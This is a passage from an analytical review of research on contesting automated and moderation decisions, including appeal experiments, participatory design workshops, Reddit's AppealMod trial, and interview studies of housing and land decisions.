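An ordinary appeal can settle only the first kind of complaint. A reviewer can restore a post, but she usually has no power to decide that the platform shouldn't moderate such posts at all or shouldn't use software to do it. If a user complains that the platform removed one joke and left up a hundred like it, the reviewer has to look at the other hundred, which she has no reason to do when the appeal form covers only one post. Under Australian law, complaints about the process go to judicial review, but participants in the experiment had to put everything into the same appeal.

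Some users also don't know what to write or what might persuade a moderator. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggested "scaffolding the appeal", for example with a structured form that shows people what the reviewer will consider. This would help someone with a good case who argues it badly. It could also discourage broader objections, since a form with questions about the post has no obvious place to say the rule is wrong.

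Vaccaro's dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), brought the slider and appeal experiments together. She concluded that both settings and appeals appear to fall short of what users need. In a design study published in 2021, she went on to ask users to imagine contestable systems.

### How much the null result shows

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a platform can make its decisions look fairer just by adding an appeal form. It is also some evidence against the workshop's claim about legitimacy, but that claim was about contestability, and participants in the experiment could only appeal decisions. They couldn't change a rule or affect how the system decided later cases.

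The experiment measured perceptions, so it cannot show that appeals are useless. If a platform wrongly suspends 1,000 people, 200 of them appeal, and reviewers restore 150 accounts, those 150 people are better off even if users report trusting the platform no more than before. No appeal in the experiment could succeed, so no participant could benefit in this way.

The hypothetical setting is another limitation. Participants who only imagine losing a post may care less about an appeal than an artist who gets customers through her account, and they may also be less angry. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower the ratings.

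The lack of winners matters more, because other evidence suggests that people judge a process largely by its result. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a series of posts, each with a randomly chosen decision. They also randomly varied who had supposedly made the decision: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants answered questions about the legitimacy of the process, meaning roughly whether they accepted its authority.

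Participants' answers depended more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who had made it. This weakens the hope that a better procedure will win over the people who lose. Legitimacy is most valuable when people accept a decision they dislike, as most Americans did after the Supreme Court settled the 2000 election in *Bush v. Gore*. If Facebook users see a process as legitimate mainly when they agree with its decisions, an appeal that always fails is very unlikely to improve their view of it.

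The process did make some difference. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries. Earlier research had suggested that juries would seem most legitimate, because they are independent of the company and represent its users. In their comments, participants also tended to prefer groups to individuals, and some would accept an algorithm if humans oversaw it.

The result for juries is a mild reason for concern about Vaccaro's program, which depends on ordinary users having a say. It is only mild because a jury of strangers ruling on someone else's post is very different from users helping to write the rules. Pan and colleagues also asked people to judge decisions as onlookers, and none of the processes was an appeal.

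### Contrary evidence from loan decisions

*Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making*, a study by a team based mainly at Delft University of Technology, found that contestability does improve perceptions of fairness. In the study, 267 people considered decisions about loan applications, some with high stakes and some with low. The researchers varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision.

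The researchers asked separately about informational fairness (what people learn about a decision) and procedural fairness (how the decision is reached). Explanations improved informational fairness, and contestability improved procedural fairness. Both kinds of fairness contributed to how fair people found the process overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

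The result may differ from the 2020 one partly because people were rating different things. Vaccaro and her co-authors asked about the algorithm's decisions, and a person can think that a lender's procedure is fair but that it got her case wrong. The subject may also matter, since loan applicants probably accept that a lender must turn some people down, whereas some participants in the moderation experiment objected to moderation itself. One scenario of each kind isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it would be a mistake to assume that a finding about Facebook posts also holds for credit.

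Human oversight made no difference in the loan study, which seems odd because so many people in the 2020 experiment had asked for a human. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) offer a possible reason in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. They argue that people want a human reviewer because they expect a human to be easier to influence, which would improve their chances of getting the result they want. In their online study, people who had a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human reviewers more strongly.

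If they are right, a human who only supervises the software gives an applicant little of what she wants, because she never gets to make her case to him. Users' requests for human review would also be weak evidence about whether humans correct more errors. An applicant may prefer a human because he might bend the rules for her, and other applicants may have good reason to object to that.

### Ban appeals on Reddit

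Atreja and colleagues studied appeals that could succeed. Volunteers moderate each Reddit community and can ban people from it, but Reddit requires them to allow appeals from anyone they ban permanently. In 2021 moderators issued more than 4.9 million permanent bans. If users had appealed 5% of those bans, moderators would have had about 250,000 appeals to read, many of them abusive.

The researchers interviewed moderators and designed a tool with them, called AppealMod. They found that users could send an appeal in seconds, while moderators spent considerable time looking into it. The moderators still wanted to talk to users directly and make each decision themselves. AppealMod therefore leaves the decision to them but requires some work from the user first. It sends the user a form with questions about their past behavior and their understanding of the community's norms, and hides the appeal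 from moderators until the user completes the form.

The team tested AppealMod for four months in r/pics, a community of more than 29 million users. They randomly gave each person who appealed either the new process or Reddit's usual one. About 70% of the people who got the form gave up, including 91.3% of those who had used toxic language. Moderators saw only 30% of the appeals in the AppealMod group but granted roughly as many as they did under the usual process. If the two groups were of similar size, an appeal that reached a moderator through AppealMod was about three times as likely to succeed as one made the usual way.

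This evidence from real bans in a real community is strong support for the claim that the form saved work, but weaker support for the claim that nobody with a good case dropped out. The form may have put off some deserving users while helping others make a better case, and the two effects could cancel out in the total. Atreja and colleagues recognize the general danger and cite research in which people found reporting online harassment burdensome. To rule it out here, someone would have to review the abandoned appeals and decide which ones moderators should have granted.

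The form follows Vaccaro's suggestion about scaffolding by telling people what moderators will consider, and everyone who completes it gets an individual reply from a human. In that sense, it gives users much of what they asked for in the 2020 experiment.

But r/pics moderators mostly wanted to know whether a banned user had reflected on her behavior and understood the rules. These questions make sense for someone who has broken a rule and wants another chance, but not for someone who has broken no rule or thinks the rule is a bad one. Brown Eyes had nothing to reflect on, and a form that asked him to show he understood Facebook's naming policy would not have addressed his complaint.

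## Design workshops and interviews with affected people

Moderators helped design AppealMod. For an earlier study, published in 2021, Vaccaro and colleagues instead held participatory design workshops with users. In participatory design, the people a system affects work with researchers to propose designs for it. Participants wanted influence over the rules, a person to hear their case and, to the researchers' surprise, sympathy.

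### Nine workshops in June 2020

The team recruited people of color, LGBTQ+ users and artists, three groups that have often had trouble with moderation. Thirty-three people took part in nine two-hour workshops, three for each group. The pandemic forced the researchers to hold the workshops on Zoom with a shared online whiteboard instead of in a meeting room. Two thirds of the participants had experienced moderation themselves or heard about it from a friend.

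Each workshop began with a news story about someone from the same community as the participants. The people of color discussed Francie Latour, who was buying groceries when a man directed a racist slur at her two young sons. She quoted him on Facebook to tell her friends what had happened, and Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes. The LGBTQ+ groups discussed Nyx Serafino, a gender-fluid sex worker who had found a community on Tumblr before the site banned adult content. The artists discussed the painter Betty Tompkins, whose account Instagram suspended after she posted a catalog page showing one of her explicit paintings.

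Participants first filled in a report card for the platform in their story. They chose the subjects as well as the grades, and a list of more than 100 values helped anyone who got stuck. The researchers then grouped similar terms and counted the people who had used them. Twenty participants named a value related to inclusivity, such as diversity or tolerance. Nineteen named competence, which included accuracy and consistency, and 14 named communication, most often as transparency.

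The high count for competence slightly weakens the case for contestability, because a platform could become more accurate without consulting anyone. But some participants were thinking of how well the news feed worked, which has little to do with moderation.

Participants next compared four ways of challenging a decision. In the existing system, a user clicks "request review" and waits for an email. The alternatives were a structured form showing what reviewers take into account, a community forum for discussing moderation, and a professional agent who would argue for the user as an actor's agent negotiates a contract. The researchers meant the exercise to get people thinking beyond current practice, and did not report which option participants preferred.

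The last two tasks were open-ended. Participants first designed a "magical mug" that could help the person in the story in any way they liked. The researchers made the mug magical so that participants wouldn't dwell on what platforms already do. Participants then designed any system, app or object that would help groups of users influence moderation, assuming the platform supported it. The researchers found three main themes in the designs and discussions: representation, communication and compassion.

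### Juries and elected boards

One participant proposed jury duty, in which Facebook would pick ten users at random, or perhaps 1,000, and ask them whether it should allow a particular kind of post. Another suggested a board, possibly elected, that would set standards and hear disputes. Of all the designs, the board comes closest to contestability as the 2021 paper defines it, because a board hearing Latour's complaint could also write an exception for users who quote abuse they have received.

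Most of the arguments for representation were practical. Participants thought members of a community would understand its language and customs better than a distant moderator. One man said women in his family call each other a word he dislikes, but that it wasn't his place to stop them. The workshops took place during the Black Lives Matter protests, and he pointed out that most people would have known nothing about George Floyd if platforms had censored violent videos.

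Participants saw problems with representation. A majority can vote against a minority, and a jury drawn at random from all of Facebook would include few members of any small group. Reserving seats for such groups raises the question of who can speak for whom. One participant, a Black man in his late forties, doubted he could speak for a Black man of 22. Others thought people could learn enough about each other's lives to judge fairly, and the workshops didn't settle this. Participants also worried that extremists would volunteer and that people picked at random wouldn't turn up.

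Some of the jury work is also distressing. One participant had read about the psychological harm to professional moderators and was reluctant to ask ordinary users to look at the same material. Vaccaro and colleagues add that the burden would fall unevenly. If every ten-person jury had to include someone from a group that makes up 2% of users, members of that group would serve five times as often as the average user.

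The researchers also warned that different rules for different communities could make moderation seem even less consistent, and that sharing decisions with users could make it harder to tell who is responsible. If an elected board had approved Facebook's name check, the company could have blamed the board.

Their main answer to the problem of burden is collective representation, in which a community gives its views as a group so that no single member has to speak for it. They don't say how the group would agree on those views. They also suggest that users could opt in to moderation by an outside organization. An arts organization, for example, could judge whether a nude is art and explain its reasoning. This would have suited the artists in the workshops, who argued at length about the line between art and vulgarity. It would help Latour less, because the friends Latour was writing to might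 never have opted in.

Platforms had already begun trying related ideas. The researchers mention Birdwatch, which Twitter introduced in 2021 to let users add notes to misleading posts. Its successor, Community Notes, shows a note only when people who have tended to disagree both rate it as helpful, which gives some protection against a simple majority deciding which notes appear. But users can't restore a deleted post with a note.

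### Better arguments and someone to hear them

Under communication, some participants wanted help making an argument, and others wanted to reach somebody with the power to act on it. One woman in an artists' group designed an exchange of evidence in which the user would show that her work had inspired or taught other people, and the platform would show whom it had offended and how it had affected them. This is closer to a hearing than to an appeal form because the platform also has to make a case.

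Another participant designed a mug into which a user pours her worries. The worries evaporate and then fill the mugs of Instagram's directors at their next board meeting, so that the directors have to discuss them. Somebody else in the group liked that the mug bypassed the moderators, who only follow guidelines. That point is fair, because a moderator who agreed with Tompkins still couldn't change the rule on nudity. Many people in Vaccaro's 2020 experiment also had objections that went beyond a single moderation decision.

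Cost is an obstacle to contestability. Participants wanted phone or video calls with moderators but admitted that a platform could not offer these to every user. One imagined Instagram telling unhappy artists that it had 100 million other people on the app, and concluded that users would have to overwhelm the company to have any effect. Another designed a mug that paid out money for lawyers. Participants also expected that a platform could appear transparent while using technical terms to avoid explaining itself.

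Vaccaro and colleagues think existing research on explanation and transparency could help platforms show that their decisions are consistent and help users build their arguments. That would improve users' appeals, but platforms would still have to pay people to read them. The researchers acknowledge that they can call for such changes but cannot make platforms adopt them.

### Compassion and the profit motive

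Compassion was the most common theme in the designs. Participants asked for moderators with more emotional intelligence, for mental health support, and for help reaching family and friends. One participant, a former college resident adviser, wanted moderators to learn a phrase from her training, "I see you, I hear you." An artist whose account had been suspended said he was so shocked that he needed two or three days to work out what had happened.

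The researchers argue that platforms design moderation mainly with malicious users in mind and pay too little attention to the people they harm by mistake. Latour lost her friends' support just when she had asked for it. The paper also cites the case of a young man who died by suicide after a suspension stopped him from doing business and his repeated appeals failed. Platforms already offer mental health resources to people who search for terms related to self-harm, and the researchers think platforms could do something similar for people they suspend.

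One participant objected that the profit motive "trumps compassion all the time." That is probably true of expensive measures such as therapy sessions or better-trained moderators. An automated apology costs almost nothing, but a company could send one and change nothing else. Compassion alone does not let anyone contest a decision under the 2021 definition. It may still affect whether people try, since someone who feels forgotten has little reason to write an appeal.

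### How the tasks shaped the designs

Only seven of the 33 participants had named compassion or something like it on their report cards. Compassion became the leading theme after the researchers asked participants to design a magical mug for a person in distress, and offers of emotional support were particularly common in the mugs. The researchers analyzed the mugs together with the final designs and gave no separate counts, so it is hard to tell how much of the theme came from the mug task.

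The workshop tasks partly prompted the other themes as well. The instructions for the mug mentioned that a structured application can help people know what to say, and the final task asked for something that would help groups of users shape moderation. This doesn't make the ideas worse, but it does make their frequency weak evidence of what users in general want. Nine workshops held over two weeks also can't establish "a growing demand for representative moderation", as Vaccaro and colleagues put it.

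They acknowledge other limits. The sample was small and self-selected, and nobody in the LGBTQ+ groups identified as nonbinary. All three stories involved serious harm, so participants might have asked for much less if they had been discussing a deleted advertisement. Nobody built any of the designs, so the study did not test whether people would turn up for the jury duty that participants proposed.

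### Appeals on Instagram and TikTok

Interviews with people who had lost content or accounts support much of what the workshop participants said about communication. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) reports interviews with 12 marginalized creators about their experiences of the platforms' automated appeals. The creators lived in the UK, Ireland, Italy, Australia and the United States, and their fields included activism, sex work and sex education. The creators found the appeals opaque and unjust, and the article compares the process to an "algorithmic cop, jury and judge". Transgender and sex-working users faced particular barriers to recovering their accounts.

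Loopholes that left room for fraud and scams were also found. This danger hardly came up in the 2021 workshops, but it matters for one of the four options Vaccaro's participants compared, hiring a professional agent. A desperate user might well pay an agent to get her account back, and would have trouble telling an honest one from a swindler.

Vaccaro's participants mostly imagined disputes between a user and a company, but other users can also start them. In *Co-designing Platform Governance Policies*, Are, Collingham and colleagues (2024) worked with affected users on better tools for flagging and appeals. They describe malicious flagging, in which people report someone they disagree with so that the platform's strict rules will remove her. A user targeted this way also needs to be able to challenge the reports against her, and an open vote on her post could give the group that reported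 her another way to get it removed.

The later project gives the compassion theme some independent support. Superbloom's *Co-designing platform policy for high-risk content creators* quotes its report as finding that moderation lacks "the necessary empathy" for users facing abuse, censorship or the loss of their livelihood.

### A warning letter from the city

Housing enforcement is different enough from social media to test how widely these findings apply. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in Europe and North America who had rented out their homes for short stays. The researchers, most of them at Delft University of Technology, based the interviews on software that Amsterdam had designed to estimate whether a reported home was an illegal holiday rental. The city had not put the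 software into use by January 2024. Participants read a letter, addressed to them by name, warning that the city had found their home to be illegally rented. The letter mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone.

All of them wanted to know why the system had picked them out. An information sheet listed the features that had raised their risk score, with +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. This partly explained the score, but they still didn't know what they had done wrong. A landlord with a valid license needs to know whether the city thinks she lacks one, and the weight given to her street won't help her find out. Yurrita and colleagues therefore distinguish an explanation of how the software reached its result from a justification, which shows that the decision is right under the rules.

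Interest in the software itself depended on expertise. People who knew little about AI mostly didn't want to know how it worked, because they couldn't see how they would use the information. Only those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question how the city had developed the model. Detailed information about a system may therefore be more useful to advocates and auditors than to most of the people its decisions affect.

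The interview findings otherwise matched those from the workshops. Participants wanted plain language and a human reviewer who would listen. Most would first try to clear up their own case, but thought challenging the algorithm itself would work better if people acted together. One said he wouldn't set out to discredit the system alone, but might join a consortium if others he knew got the same letter.

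They also felt that correcting the city's mistakes wasn't their job, a complaint the 2021 study barely touches. A few wanted compensation for their time if the accusation proved false, and one said that city employees should contest the AI's result before sending any letter. Another wanted the city to contact people and discuss the case before issuing a warning. Vaccaro's participants had worried about the work of judging other people's posts, while these participants resented having to defend themselves. Their objection is fair for any system that relies on complaints to find its errors, because it leaves that work to the people it has wronged.

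Some participants also asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to question the city for them. All this takes staff, and Yurrita and colleagues recognize that public agencies don't have enough. They suggest that chatbots could do some of the reviewers' work, but only if people still feel heard. They write that an agency may have to stop using the AI if it can't give people a meaningful way to contest its decisions.

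These results generalize only to a limited extent because every participant had at least a bachelor's degree and none faced a real fine. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, although reading it led some participants to question the algorithm.

Yurrita Semperena's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, includes the interviews and another study of human involvement. In that study, human involvement made decisions seem fairer, unlike the human oversight in the Delft loan experiment. People's views depended partly on who the decision-maker was and where the data came from.

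### Help from other people

Those landlords were well educated and used to dealing with digital platforms. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied people with much less power. Some were Irula villagers near Chennai, India, who were applying for free land deeds. The Irula are an Indigenous people with a long history of displacement. Others were seeking or trying to keep housing assistance around Boston. Officials made these decisions without algorithms, and the researchers wanted to understand the existing inequities before anyone automated the process.

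The researchers found that information about a decision was necessary but rarely enough. People succeeded because NGO workers, case managers and lawyers stayed with them throughout. They call this "accompaniment", the physician Paul Farmer's term for medical care that includes solidarity with patients and help with their circumstances. In India, officials sometimes claimed they had never received an application. The NGO's coordinators, who were Irula themselves, told families to keep a dated copy and had the official sign it at each follow-up meeting. In Boston, a tenant facing the loss of her housing might simply apologize and promise that it wouldn't happen again. A lawyer would tell the housing authority that the tenant was in treatment and explain what her doctor would do to prevent a repeat.

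One Boston case complicates the claim in "Algorithmic Appeals" that a person needs to understand a decision to contest it. The housing authority refused priority status to a woman who had immigrated from El Salvador. She won her appeal with a case manager's help, but told the researchers that she still didn't understand the refusal. Her case manager was the one who had to understand it. Designers who write explanations only for the decision subject may leave out the person who will use them.

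The same woman said she would not appeal again, because she was grateful to be in the United States and didn't want to bother anybody. Reluctance like hers is a serious problem for contestability as a way of finding errors, because a company that looks for patterns in its appeals will learn only about the kinds of people who appeal. Complaint rights like those in European law also don't help people who won't use them.

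The Irula applicants were more willing to push back, especially as a group, but they had reason to fear retaliation. Residents of one village said that a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. Vaccaro's participants in the 2021 workshops worried mainly that platforms would ignore them, and said little about being punished for complaining. The closest comment was one participant's suspicion that a flagged account is more likely to get flagged again.

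Collective action worked in both places. In India, a woman whose husband had disappeared couldn't get a widow's card because she had no death certificate. The head of the district administration repeatedly refused her and others like her, then issued the cards right away when they protested together and drew press coverage. Karusala and colleagues leave open whether such exceptions become policy. Around Boston, legal advocates used public consultations to shorten the period that criminal record checks cover, which changed the rule for later applicants too. This is a kind of representation, but people with training and institutional backing did much of the work that Vaccaro's participants had imagined volunteers doing.

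The researchers suggest ways to build some of this help into software without replacing the advocates. An application system could ask people whether they would like an advocate to contact them. It could also request more information before refusing someone whose case falls close to the cutoff.

One lawyer they interviewed was preparing a case against a tenant-screening algorithm that private landlords used. Housing NGOs helped find people the algorithm had rejected, and the lawyer's side recruited them as plaintiffs and helped them deal with their rejections. These relationships made it possible to investigate why the algorithm had rejected them and to test which applications it would accept.
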